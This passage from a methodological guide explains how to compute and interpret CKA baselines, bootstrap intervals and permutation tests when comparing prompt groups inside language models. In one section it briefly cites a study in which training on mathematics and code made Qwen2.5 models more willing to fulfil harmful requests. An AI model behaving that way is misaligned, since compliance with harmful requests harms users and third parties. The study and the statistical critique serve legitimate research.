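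The average patterns also contain any drift with depth that all prompts share. If this drift dominates, the ratio will be close to 1 however differently the model treats the two groups. The researcher should therefore estimate the drift, again from prompts outside both groups, subtract it, and recompute the ratio.

### Noise ceilings and the correction for attenuation

Psychologists have used a ratio of this form since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed the correction for attenuation. If two tests each measure an ability with some random error, the correlation between the tests is lower than the correlation between the abilities. A test's reliability is its correlation with a repetition of itself. Dividing the correlation between the tests by the geometric mean of their reliabilities recovers the correlation between the abilities.

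Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask how well a model predicts brain activity. Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model could not predict them exactly. The highest score that a model could reach is called the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, trace one common estimate to work by Hsu and colleagues in 2004. Researchers present the same stimuli several times, split the presentations at random into two halves, and correlate the average response in one half with the average in the other. If the correlation is r, the estimated ceiling is

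√(2r / (1 + r))

The fraction 2r/(1 + r) is the Spearman–Brown correction, which adjusts for the extra noise in each half, which contains only half the data. A correlation of 0.6 between halves gives a ceiling of 0.87.

Other studies compare the pattern of distances between stimuli instead of the responses themselves. The ceiling is then the agreement between participants' patterns. To find its lower bound, researchers correlate each participant's pattern with the average of all the others. For the upper bound, they include the participant in that average. When the data are noisy, the upper bound is too high because each participant's pattern is partly correlated with its own noise. Tan and Deng therefore report their results relative to the lower bound, and their best vision model reached 51% of it.

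Tan and Deng used the same ratio as the table above. They wanted to know whether the brain's arrangement of street scenes depends on what the viewer is about to judge, such as safety or beauty. They split the participants into halves and measured how well the halves agreed when both were about to make the same judgement, which gave a reliability for each judgement. They compared one half's pattern before one judgement with the other half's pattern before a different judgement, and divided the similarity by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. They averaged the similarities over 20 random splits before taking the ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean that the arrangement does not depend on the judgement. They chose this measure because the judgements differ in reliability, so the raw similarities are not comparable.

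Several assumptions behind these methods fail when a researcher applies CKA to different inputs:

- Noise ceilings assume that each recording is a fixed signal plus noise. Two presentations of one photograph fit this description, but two arithmetic problems are different inputs. The differences between their activations are the model's response to different content, and running more prompts will not average them away.
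- The correction for attenuation assumes that the errors on the two sides are independent. Trajectories from both groups share the order of the layers, the drift with depth and often the opening tokens, all of which raise the cross-group score along with the baselines.
- Correlations between unrelated measurements average 0. Ordinary CKA scores do not, as the previous section explained.
- The Spearman–Brown correction describes how averaging more repetitions reduces noise. It doesn't describe what happens to CKA when a matrix gains rows, so the researcher should compute the cross-group score on halves instead of trying to correct the baselines up to full size.

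The score between two groups can also exceed a within-group baseline. With baselines of 0.90 and 0.35, two groups with the same average pattern would score 0.56 against each other, well above the 0.35 baseline for dilemmas.

The assumption of a common signal is often doubtful in neuroscience too. Maier and colleagues show that when the repetitions come from different people, whose brains express the same signal in different ways, one standard estimator counts those differences as noise and underestimates the ceiling. Prompts in a group present a similar problem, since nobody expects them all to produce the same pattern. The ratio is still a useful measure of how similar the average patterns are, but it is not a "true" CKA with the noise removed.

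### How similar are networks trained on the same task?

Networks trained to do the same thing can have baselines that are not close to 1, as Park (2026) found in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. He trained small transformers from three random seeds on each of seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks saw city identifiers and answers, but not coordinates. He then used CKA to compare how the networks represented the cities.

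Networks trained on the same task differed substantially from one seed to another, even though the networks reached high accuracy on six of the seven tasks. The differences between tasks were still clear, and networks trained on distances were especially unlike the rest. Training on several tasks reduced the variability. Networks trained on two or three tasks each, with no task in common, scored about 0.85 on average in the later layers.

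These comparisons are between networks, so they don't predict the baseline for two groups of prompts in one network. They show that networks can perform equally well on the same task and still have representations with quite different geometry, as measured by CKA. If two networks trained on different tasks score 0.5, the difference between the tasks may therefore account for only part of the distance from 1.

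*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge* compares transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one step at a time, and reports baselines between random seeds of the same architecture and a normalised index of convergence. On a task with nested brackets, the index was 0.90 between two types of recurrent network and 0.55 to 0.68 between recurrent networks and transformers. CKA between architectures stayed moderate even when all the networks performed near chance, so the paper warns that it can reflect shared shortcuts or properties of the data instead of a shared solution.

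### Can CKA tell groups apart?

A baseline is useful only if the measure gives higher scores within groups than across them when the groups differ. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this for 24 similarity measures, including linear CKA. They trained groups of five networks, each group under a different condition, and gave all the networks the same test inputs. In one test, the groups differed in how many of their training labels were random. In another, they differed in how reliably a clue planted in the training data indicated the right answer. In a third, they differed in how much the researchers had altered the training examples to make the networks robust.

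For each test, Klabunde and colleagues ranked all pairs of networks by similarity and scored the ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. The score is 1 if every within-group pair ranks above every cross-group pair. A random ranking would score roughly the proportion of pairs that are within-group, which is 0.17 for five groups of five networks. The table gives linear CKA's results for one network and dataset of each type.

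| Difference between groups | Graph network | Language model | Image network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Planted clue | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Altered training examples | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

CKA separated the groups perfectly or almost perfectly in the image network. It did much worse in the language model, a version of BERT that classified film reviews. Its score of 0.38 for the planted clue means that many cross-group pairs looked more alike than within-group pairs. None of the other measures scored above 0.64 there. Linear CKA still ranked first across all the tests on language models.

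Some of these failures may come from the groups rather than the measure. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the networks behaved as intended, but acknowledge that they could not fully control what the networks learned. CKA still missed differences that they had deliberately trained into the networks, so a cross-group score close to the baselines is weak evidence that a language model treats two groups of inputs alike.

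The researcher can adapt the ranking test to prompts by counting, for each arithmetic problem, how often another arithmetic problem scores higher with it than a dilemma does. Klabunde and colleagues call the equivalent figure for networks the conformity rate. She should report this rate separately for each group. With baselines of 0.90 and 0.35, it would be near 100% for arithmetic problems but could be about 50% for dilemmas.

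### Baselines for prompts in one model

*Identity as Attractor* (Vasilenko, 2026) tested whether a document that defines an AI agent's identity puts Llama 3.1 8B in a distinctive internal state. It compared distances within and between two groups of prompts. The first group contained one such document and seven paraphrases of it. The second contained seven documents of similar length and format that defined other agents, such as a financial analyst and a fitness coach. The paper averaged each document's activations over its tokens and compared the averages using cosine distance, not CKA.

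At layer 16, the average distance was 0.012 within the first group and 0.033 between the groups. The results were similar at the other two layers and in a second model, Gemma 2 9B. Vasilenko tested several alternative explanations. Replacing the other agents' command blocks with those from the original document changed the average distance between groups by only 0.0009. Cutting every document to its first 512 tokens, which removes differences in length, left a clear gap at layer 8 (0.014 within the group and 0.025 between groups).

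Token position mattered far more. When Vasilenko used the last token's activation at layer 8 instead of the average over all tokens, the distances were 0.234 within the group and 0.238 between groups, so the effect disappeared. He attributes this to the last token mainly encoding what comes next.

These results show that paraphrases of one document are closer to each other than to documents about other agents, but not that identity documents are special, because paraphrases of a recipe might cluster just as tightly. Vasilenko also includes only one baseline, the distances within the first group. He doesn't measure distances among the documents about the seven other agents, which describe different jobs and may be as far from each other as from the original. Paraphrases of the financial analyst's document would have provided a second baseline with the same range of content. The p-values from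 his main test, as low as 1.6 × 10⁻³⁷, are also far too small, because the test treats 84 distances between only 15 documents as independent.

Usama and Chang come closer to a within-group baseline for CKA. In their study of system prompts, they counted a layer as modified if its CKA score with and without the prompt was below 0.95. They justified this threshold with a split-half comparison under identical prompts, which averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They say that 0.95 is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but by their own figures it is about 16 below, which is still far outside the baseline's range.

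A comparison under identical prompts doesn't show how much adding any instruction at all would lower the score. Four of Usama and Chang's 20 system prompts, which they call minimal, are a better baseline for this because they contain almost no instruction. Averaged over 14 models, minimal prompts modified 4.9% of layers, safety prompts 7.3%, prompts about subject areas 26.2%, formatting prompts 44.5% and personas 50.3%. The difference between safety and minimal prompts was not statistically significant, which is stronger evidence than the threshold for their claim that safety instructions barely change the geometry.

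They also apply one threshold to every model, and the share of modified layers ranges from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Outlier dimensions may explain some of this range, since they are very large in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and can keep CKA near 1 whatever the instruction. Measuring each model's scores against its own scores for minimal prompts would make the models easier to compare.

### Ratios to a reference condition

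Researchers sometimes divide by the result for a reference group instead of using within-group baselines. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied why training on mathematics and code made two Qwen2.5 models more willing to fulfil harmful requests. At each layer, they measured the CKA distance (1 minus CKA) between a model's representations before and after training, and divided the distance for harmful requests by the distance for harmless ones. A ratio above 1 means training changed the geometry of the representations more for harmful requests.

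In the smaller model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23. In the larger model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19 and fell to between 0.70 and 0.91 in the last layers. Zhu and colleagues used these results to help decide which layers to protect during training.

Each comparison here uses the same inputs in two versions of a model, so the pairing is exact, but the ratio has no baseline. The harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets, which may differ in length, topic spread and effective dimensions, and two sets of harmless requests might also give a ratio of 1.25. Computing the ratio for several pairs of harmless sets would show how large it has to be before it counts as evidence about safety. The ratio is also unstable when both distances are close to 0, as Zhu and colleagues note they are in the early layers. Distances of 0.002 and 0.001 give a ratio of 2,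 although training has hardly changed the representations of either group.

No published study appears to report CKA within and across two groups of inputs on layer-by-layer trajectories from a single model. The ProcGen control has a within-group baseline, but its rows are observations from many levels, not the steps of one input's trajectory. Usama and Chang keep the user's query the same in each comparison. The procedures above combine existing parts: the all-pairs average from comparisons between random seeds, split halves and the normalised ratio from neuroscience, and matched control prompts from studies like Vasilenko's. Nobody has tested the combination on a model in which the correct answer is known, so a researcher should first try it on two random subsets of one group, where the ratio should be close to 1. She should also estimate the uncertainty in each baseline, since a gap between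 0.38 and 0.35 could easily be due to her choice of prompts.

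## How should bootstrap intervals be computed and read?

If the researcher had written 50 different arithmetic problems and 50 different moral dilemmas, her baselines and cross-group score would have been slightly different. The bootstrap estimates how much these numbers would vary across new sets of prompts, using only the prompts she already has.

### How the bootstrap works

The bootstrap treats a sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. To find the uncertainty in the average length of her 50 arithmetic problems, for example, the researcher would:

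1. Draw 50 problems at random from the 50, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the average length of the redrawn set.
3. Repeat both steps many times.
4. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is a 95% bootstrap interval.

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for Shesha, a Python package that computes CKA and similar measures, suggests 200 to 500 resamples for exploration and 1,000 to 10,000 for publication. More resamples make the ends of the interval more precise, but they add no information about prompts outside the original sample.

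The resampling unit is the item that the bootstrap redraws. The units have to be independent, and the choice of unit determines which uncertainty the interval covers. Redrawing prompts measures the uncertainty due to the choice of prompts in this one model. It doesn't show whether another model would give the same result.

### Redrawing matched rows

When the rows are matched prompts, the researcher resamples matched pairs. She draws 50 row numbers with replacement, takes those rows from both matrices, and recomputes CKA. Drawing rows separately for each matrix would destroy the pairing and produce chance-level scores.

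The within-group baselines add more matrices whose rows must stay aligned during resampling. Suppose a researcher has 50 stories, each with two arithmetic questions and two moral questions, as in the earlier design. For each bootstrap sample, she should draw stories with replacement, keep all four versions of each story drawn, and recompute both baselines and the cross-group score.

Sometimes the prompts are not independent. If 50 arithmetic problems were made by putting different numbers into ten templates, the unit to resample is the template. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) always redraws clusters of related observations, not single rows, because a bootstrap over correlated rows understates the variance. For one result, it had 670 model responses to 52 prompts but not the individual judgments needed for a bootstrap, so it used a standard formula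 for a proportion with a sample size of 52 instead of 670. This makes the interval roughly three and a half times as wide.

### Redrawing whole trajectories

If each prompt has its own trajectory across layers, the unit to resample is the prompt with all its layers. Layers are not a random sample from a population of layers, and neighbouring ones are strongly related. Resampling them individually could draw layer 7 three times and omit layer 12, which no new prompt could produce. The tokens of one answer should be kept together for the same reasons.

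The pairwise scores are not independent either. With 20 prompts per group, the 400 cross-group scores come from only 40 prompts, so one unusual arithmetic problem affects 20 scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose also that half of the variance comes from prompts that score consistently high or low, with each group contributing equally, and the other half is specific to each pair. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval of about ±0.01 around the average, but the correct interval is about ±0.03.

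The procedure for 50 prompts per group is:

1. Compute CKA between every two of the 100 trajectories and store the scores in a grid.
2. Draw 50 arithmetic problems with replacement and, separately, 50 dilemmas.
3. Look up the scores for the redrawn prompts and average them to get the two baselines and the cross-group score. In the baselines, leave out every pair in which both draws are the same prompt.
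4. Subtract the cross-group score from each baseline, and record the two gaps.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and take the percentiles of each gap.

Redrawing both groups at once slightly overstates the uncertainty in the cross-group score. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in brain studies when the bootstrap redraws both people and stimuli. The bootstrap counts the variance specific to each person-stimulus pair three times instead of once. The paper's correction also redraws each factor alone, doubles the sum of those two variances, and subtracts the variance from redrawing both. In the example with 20 prompts per group, the correction only lowers the standard error from 0.017 to 0.016, but it matters more when the pair-specific variance is large or the groups are small.

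### Duplicate rows raise the score

A bootstrap resample of 50 prompts contains about 32 distinct ones, and for large samples the distinct proportion approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Duplicates do little harm when the statistic is an average, but CKA compares every pair of rows. If a prompt appears twice, its inner product with itself fills two off-diagonal cells of the Gram matrix as well as two diagonal ones.

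On average, 99 cells in a redrawn 50 by 50 Gram matrix compare a prompt with itself, up from 50 in the original matrix. These cells cause the upward bias of ordinary CKA. They make up about the same share of the matrix as in a fresh sample of 25 prompts, so the bias is about as large as it would be with 25 prompts. If both groups have a participation ratio of 20 in the population, the chance level rises from about 0.29 to about 0.45. If the observed score were 0.60, the redraws would then average about 0.69. With a standard deviation of 0.03 across redraws, the interval would run from 0.63 to 0.75 and exclude the observed score.

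Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, provide data that show the effect. They studied models that take both images and text, and used CKA to compare a model's representations of images with its representations of the accompanying text. To check one model, Cambrian, they drew samples of four sizes with replacement from 5,000 image-text pairs, 1,000 times each. These are the results at layer 15:

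| Pairs drawn | Average CKA | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.3844 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.3616 | 0.0011 |
| 2,000 | 0.3489 | 0.0008 |
| 5,000 | 0.3413 | 0.0004 |

Zhu and Wu conclude that the scores are stable, but the averages for 500 and 5,000 pairs differ by 0.043, more than 30 times the larger standard error. They measure bias relative to the average for 5,000 draws. They acknowledge that this average is not the population value, but it is also too high because of duplicates. The averages rise almost linearly with the expected proportion of self-comparisons. Extending the line gives estimates of about 0.336 for the 5,000 original pairs and 0.331 for an unlimited sample. If the standard errors describe the spread of the redrawn scores, as they usually do, a 95% interval for 5,000 draws would be about 0.3405 to 0.3421, which excludes both estimates.

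When a user requests an interval, the Shesha software returns the average score across the bootstrap redraws instead of the original score, so the user sees only the inflated number.

### Self-comparisons in the baseline

Duplicates distort a within-group baseline for trajectories in a different way. If the same prompt fills two places in a redraw, the baseline includes that prompt's score with itself, which is 1. Any two draws from n prompts are the same prompt with probability 1/n, so the expected baseline is

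(1 − 1/n) × true average + 1/n

With 10 prompts and a true average of 0.50, this is 0.55. With 50 prompts it is 0.51.

The cross-group score doesn't change, because no prompt belongs to both groups. The error therefore creates a gap between the baselines and the cross-group score even when they are equal. If all the averages were 0.50 and each group had 10 prompts, the baselines in the redraws would exceed the cross-group score by 0.05 on average.

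### Remedies and their costs

Leaving out the self-pairs, as in step 3 of the procedure, fixes this for trajectories. The average baseline over all redraws then equals the original baseline. Each redraw uses fewer pairs, but this matters only for very small groups. Schütt and colleagues also leave out self-pairs when they redraw experimental conditions, and their simulations confirm that this gives a good estimate of how much scores vary over new conditions.

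When the rows are prompts, debiased CKA alone does not remove the bias caused by duplicates in the bootstrap redraws. It deletes the diagonal of the Gram matrix, but duplicates also put self-comparisons off the diagonal. Averaged over all possible redraws, the debiased estimate of HSIC (CKA's numerator) equals the ordinary, biased estimate from the original sample. In the example with a participation ratio of 20, debiased CKA for unrelated prompts would be about 0 in the original sample and about 0.29 in the redraws.

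The researcher could also delete the off-diagonal self-comparisons, but she would then need a modified estimator, because the debiasing formula assumes that only the diagonal is missing. She should also test any software she uses. Shesha's function for debiased CKA, as shown in the source code on its documentation site, leaves the diagonal in the first term of the formula. It would return 0.4 for the mismatched four-point example, whose correct debiased score is −0.5 and whose ordinary score is 0.5.

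Subsampling without replacement avoids duplicates altogether. *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020) recommends it for a different statistic, which artificial ties between duplicates push up even when the two variables are unrelated. For CKA, the researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Compute debiased CKA on all 50 matched pairs.
2. Draw 25 of the pairs without replacement and compute debiased CKA on them.
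3. Repeat step 2 a few thousand times and take the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Report the score from step 1, plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

Half-samples need no adjustment for their size if the statistic behaves roughly like an average. Smaller samples vary more, but half-samples overlap, which reduces the variation by the same factor. Subsamples of m pairs out of n need their standard deviation multiplied by √(m/(n − m)), which is 2 when 40 of 50 pairs are kept. Debiased CKA is erratic with few rows, so the interval may be too wide. The interval can also extend above 1, because the method assumes that errors are symmetric.

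### The interval for the gap

The researcher wants to know whether prompts resemble members of their own group more than members of the other, so she needs an interval for the within-group baseline minus the cross-group score. Computing separate intervals for the two scores and checking for overlap often misses real differences.

Suppose the arithmetic baseline is 0.50 and the cross-group score is 0.42, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their intervals, 0.44 to 0.56 and 0.36 to 0.48, overlap. But both scores use the same arithmetic problems, and a redraw with many unusual problems lowers both. If their correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the gap is only 0.019, and the interval for the gap is 0.04 to 0.12. The eval-toolkit documentation page *Comparison & confidence intervals* makes the same point about comparing two models on the same examples: an example that is hard for one model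 is usually hard for the other, so using the same redraw for both scores cancels much of the sampling noise in the gap.

The researcher should report the gap between the within-group baseline and the cross-group score separately for each group. In the earlier case, with baselines of 0.90 and 0.35 and a cross-group score of 0.35, the gaps are 0.55 and 0. Reporting only their average, 0.275, would hide the difference between the groups.

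In the notation of the previous section, the average gap estimates half the squared distance between the two groups' average g matrices. This squared distance is the sum of the matrices' squared lengths minus twice their inner product. The true value of the average gap is therefore 0 if the two groups have the same average g matrix and positive otherwise.

That property causes a problem near 0. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study a relative of CKA that is also a distance between patterns of similarity. They recommend the bootstrap for estimating its variance, but warn that the bootstrap is unreliable when the distance is at or near 0. There, the contributions of individual prompts cancel, leaving only terms that depend on pairs, and redrawing does not reproduce the distribution of those terms correctly. The average gap has the same problem. A bootstrap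 interval is suitable for describing the size of a clear gap, but a permutation test is better for determining whether a gap exists.

### Shuffling the group labels

The test estimates how large the average gap would be if the labels "arithmetic" and "dilemma" made no difference to the scores. The researcher pools the 100 prompts, randomly assigns 50 to each label, and recomputes the average gap. She repeats this several thousand times and counts how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. She then computes the p-value with the same formula as in the row-permutation test. For trajectories, the test takes little compute because every shuffle reuses the same grid of scores. The shuffled gaps average exactly 0 over all possible assignments.

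Shuffling has to match the experimental design. If each story has arithmetic and moral versions, the researcher should shuffle labels only within a story. Prompts that share a template should all get the same label in each shuffle.

This test differs from shuffling rows, which checks whether the pairing of rows carries information. The "stimulus-label randomization test" in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* checks whether two tables of distances are related. Despite its name, it does not test group labels.

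A small p-value shows that the prompts are not interchangeable between groups, but it doesn't identify the difference responsible, which could be length or punctuation. It also doesn't test the average patterns alone. If one group is more varied than the other, the prompts are not interchangeable even when the averages match, and this can distort the p-value, especially when the groups differ in size.

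### Testing many layers

A researcher who tests one gap per layer in a 32-layer network runs 32 tests. If no layer had a real gap, testing each at the 5% level would still produce 1.6 false positives on average. The chance of at least one would be 81% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so false positives tend to come in runs, which can look like a convincing pattern.

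The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer would need a p-value of at most 0.0016, which takes at least 639 shuffles to reach. The correction controls the chance of any false positive but is stricter than necessary when layers are strongly related.

Label shuffling is a better alternative. In each shuffle, the researcher applies the same shuffled labels at every layer, divides each layer's gap by the standard deviation of that layer's gaps across shuffles, and keeps the largest result. She then divides each layer's real gap by the same standard deviation and compares it with the distribution of these maxima. Because the shuffles preserve the relations between layers, the threshold is no stricter than necessary.

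If she can accept a few false positives among many findings, she can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the 32 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/32. The layers with the k smallest p-values count as findings. The procedure keeps the expected share of false findings to at most 5% if the tests are independent or positively related. *Convergence Without Understanding* applies it across levels of problem difficulty instead of layers.

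### What published studies redraw

Intervals for CKA in the literature describe different kinds of uncertainty, because studies resample different things. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested whether 10,000 images are enough to compare two vision models. They computed linear CKA for every pair of six models on 500 sets of 10,000 ImageNet images and found that the scores hardly varied. They call these sets bootstrap samples in one place and randomly sampled subsets in another. The distinction matters little here, because ImageNet is so large that few images would appear twice in a set. This approach measures variation over new images directly, but it requires far more inputs than a single score uses, so it isn't possible with only 50 prompts.

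*Convergence Without Understanding* reports 95% intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples for averages over the 91 pairs of 14 models, but does not specify what it resamples. If it resamples the 91 scores as if they were independent, the intervals could be up to 3.6 times too narrow, because each model contributes to 13 scores. Resampling the 14 models, and excluding comparisons of a model with itself, would avoid this. Resampling the problems instead would test whether the result holds for new problems.

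*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) resamples whole pairs of networks, which is correct because the two networks in each pair share their starting weights. Each pair of small image classifiers started from identical weights, learned two tasks in opposite orders, and then trained identically on a common task. Mutlu measured the remaining difference as 1 minus the average CKA at two layers. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached nearly the same accuracy, but the difference still averaged 0.139, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.127 to 0.153 from 10,000 resamples.

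One of his smaller experiments shows how the bootstrap fails with few units. For each of five starting seeds, he changed the networks' activation function and compared the remaining difference with that of the original networks. The difference fell by 0.040 on average, with a bootstrap interval of 0.018 to 0.077 for the reduction. The interval excludes 0, but a t-test on the same five values gave p = 0.097 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = 0.0625.

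The bootstrap interval could not have included 0 because all five seeds showed a reduction, and resampling five positive numbers always gives a positive average. But if the change had no effect, all five seeds would move in the same direction one time in 16. A t interval from the same data would run from about −0.01 to 0.09, which includes 0. Mutlu appropriately treats the result as directional evidence only.

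Other statistics have the same problem. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found that when a table has few rows, redrawing them creates so many duplicates that the redrawn data vary less than the original data, which makes the intervals too narrow. A researcher with five or ten prompts per group should rely on label shuffling, and write more prompts before reporting an interval.

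### What no interval repairs

Bootstrapping holds the pairing, the estimator and the source of the prompts fixed, so the interval can be narrow even when the estimate is meaningless. For example, if a researcher pairs arithmetic problems with dilemmas in file order and then resamples the pairs, every resample keeps that arbitrary pairing.

Redrawing also doesn't remove bias. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, average CKA between models is 0.830 on easy problems but 0.912 on the five problems that every model solved. The paper suggests that the small sample may be partly responsible. With five inputs, even unrelated representations would score 0.75 if their participation ratios were 3. Redrawing the models would give an interval around 0.912 with this bias still in it. Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The square of their own distance does have one, but unlike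 CKA, that distance changes with the scale of the activations.

Redrawing also cannot correct a confounded choice of prompts. If every arithmetic problem ends in a question mark and every dilemma ends in a full stop, the same is true in every redrawn set, and the interval for the gap will exclude 0 if punctuation alone is enough to separate the groups. Collecting more prompts of the same kind only narrows the interval. *Contravariance Theory* notes that the error from uniform sampling shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the score from a biased set of stimuli converges to the score for a different distribution of tasks. The researcher has to rewrite the prompts to remove the effect of punctuation.

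## What does low cross-group similarity show about shared internal structure?

Suppose the researcher's two groups of prompts now share a template and end with the same punctuation, and she has a sound rule for pairing rows. The within-group baselines are 0.90 for arithmetic problems and 0.88 for moral dilemmas, the cross-group score is 0.35, and the bootstrap intervals for both gaps lie well above 0.

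She can conclude that, on these prompts and at these layers, the dominant geometry differs more between the groups than within them. This conclusion is limited to the dominant geometry because the largest principal components determine most of the score. If her rows are layers, the geometry is the shape of each prompt's path through the network. In that case, arithmetic problems follow paths of similar shape, and so do dilemmas, but the shapes differ between the two groups.

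Researchers usually want to conclude something stronger:

- The model uses different features for the two groups. A feature is a property that the activations represent, such as the size of a quantity.
- The two groups occupy different subspaces of activation space.
- The model handles the groups with different circuits. A circuit is a set of attention heads and neurons that together carry out a computation.
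- The groups have no mechanism in common, meaning that no part of the computation controls the model's answers in the same way in both.

CKA does not establish any of these claims, although a low score can make some of them more likely.

### Why low similarity might indicate separate processing

The best empirical argument is that CKA often changes along with behavior. Usama and Chang compared each model's share of modified layers (those with CKA below 0.95) with how much its answers varied across system prompts. They measured variation with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words two texts share. Models with more modified layers gave more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761 over 17 models. At the extremes, 4.2% of SmolLM2-1.7B's layers were modified and its variation was 0.493, while the figures for OLMo-2-7B were 68.8% and 0.683.

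The correlation was still 0.645 without the formatting prompts, which change the wording of an answer mechanically. The reported p-value of 0.032 is what 11 models would produce, not 14 or 17. Personas that called for more unusual language also modified more layers. "Shakespearean actor" modified 61.2% of layers and "kindergarten teacher" modified 36.2%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family and none of them had more than 20.1% modified layers, so the correlation partly compares one family with the rest. The correlation also concerns how strongly each model responds to system prompts in general. A model can give very different answers by running the same computation on different inputs, and a correlation across models cannot rule this out.

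*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, averaged over many decoding tasks. To see why, suppose the researcher gives each matched pair of prompts a random target value, forming a list z. She predicts z linearly, once from the arithmetic activations and once from the dilemma activations. If she penalises large weights heavily, the predictions are proportional to XX'z and YY'z. The inner product of the two predictions, averaged over random targets, is tr(XX'YY'), the numerator of CKA.

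A low score therefore means that, for a typical random target, a linear readout gives unrelated results for the two groups. Later layers also read from these activations, so a low score is some reason to expect them to treat matched prompts differently. But the readouts a model needs for its particular tasks could agree even when the average agreement over random targets is low. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* uses CKA only to describe global geometry and warns against treating it as a proxy for task equivalence.

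A third argument comes from *Contravariance Theory*, which proves that if two networks without redundant units match at their final layer up to a linear map, they almost always match at earlier layers too. Unrelated representations in two such networks would therefore indicate that the networks differ in function. However, the paper also proves that ordinary CKA can be close to 0 even when representations match exactly in this sense.

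### Different features

The proof uses two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. Network A contains M copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, while network B contains one copy of the first and M copies of the second. In each network, the next layer's weights divide the work among the copies, so the outputs are identical. An invertible linear map also turns one representation exactly into the other. If the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then

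CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

CKA is 1 with one copy, 0.20 with ten, and 0.02 with a hundred. *Contravariance Theory* also proves that CKA returns to 1 after a correction that removes the copies, differences in scale, and redundant features.

In the running example, both groups pass through the same units, so the number of copies cannot differ between them, but the variance of each feature can. Suppose the model represents two features of every prompt, the amount of money at stake and the number of people affected. The arithmetic problems have ten times as much variance in the first feature as in the second, and the dilemmas have the reverse. Even if matched prompts have the same relative position on both features, and the features lie along the same directions in both groups, the cross-group score is 20/101, or about 0.20. Both baselines could still be 1. The low score would come from the range of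 prompts the researcher wrote, not from different features.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that applying an increasing function to all the distances between inputs can bring CKA close to 0. This happens when the inputs vary along few directions relative to the number of inputs. The order of the distances does not change, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours.

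The main example is an idealised form of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to place related items close together. Two networks learn the same relation between items but have different training objectives. With enough data, if the squared distance between two items is D in the first network, it is 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the second, where t is a temperature setting. At a temperature of 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.99 and 2.00. Both networks rank the distances in the same order, but in the second, all the items outside a small neighbourhood of a given item are almost equally far from it. CKA between the networks stays below 1 however much data they are trained on.

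In a third case, both networks have the same objective. Shi and colleagues also analysed linear autoencoders, which compress their input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Two runs on the same data, started from different random weights, can both reach the best possible reconstruction. Any linear readout that works on one run's representation then has an equivalent on the other's. Yet with ordinary gradient training, in the limit of very small steps, CKA between the runs is below 1 with probability 1, and more data does not raise it to 1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, does raise it to 1 when both runs use the same data.

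These results prove that representations with the same features can have a low CKA score, but they don't show that this is common. Shi and colleagues confirmed their main predictions in the idealised models, but several predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. Both papers compare different networks on the same inputs. The algebra also applies to two groups of inputs because CKA depends only on the two Gram matrices, but nobody has measured how often shared features occur with low scores in a single language model.

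The researcher can check for distorted distances by measuring neighbour overlap. For each arithmetic problem, she takes its five nearest neighbours and calculates what fraction of their paired dilemmas are among the five nearest neighbours of the matching dilemma. With 50 pairs, random pairing gives an average overlap of 5/49, or about 0.10. If the overlap is as high across groups as within them, the low CKA score probably reflects how the prompts are spaced rather than which ones the model groups together.

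To test whether the groups use the same feature, she needs probe transfer, which means training a linear probe on one group and testing it on the other. She could give both groups a shared property by ending every prompt with a yes-or-no question, then train a probe on arithmetic problems to predict the model's answer. If the probe were right on 90% of new arithmetic problems and 88% of the dilemmas, that would show that both groups encode the answer along largely the same direction, whatever the CKA score.

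Accuracy of 50% would be ambiguous, because an offset between the groups could put all the dilemmas on the same side of the probe's boundary even if the direction is the same. She should subtract each group's mean before training and testing. If the transfer still fails, she should train a second probe on the dilemmas. If the second probe succeeds on new dilemmas, the model encodes the answer in both groups but along different directions. If it also fails, the answer may not be linearly readable from dilemmas at that layer.

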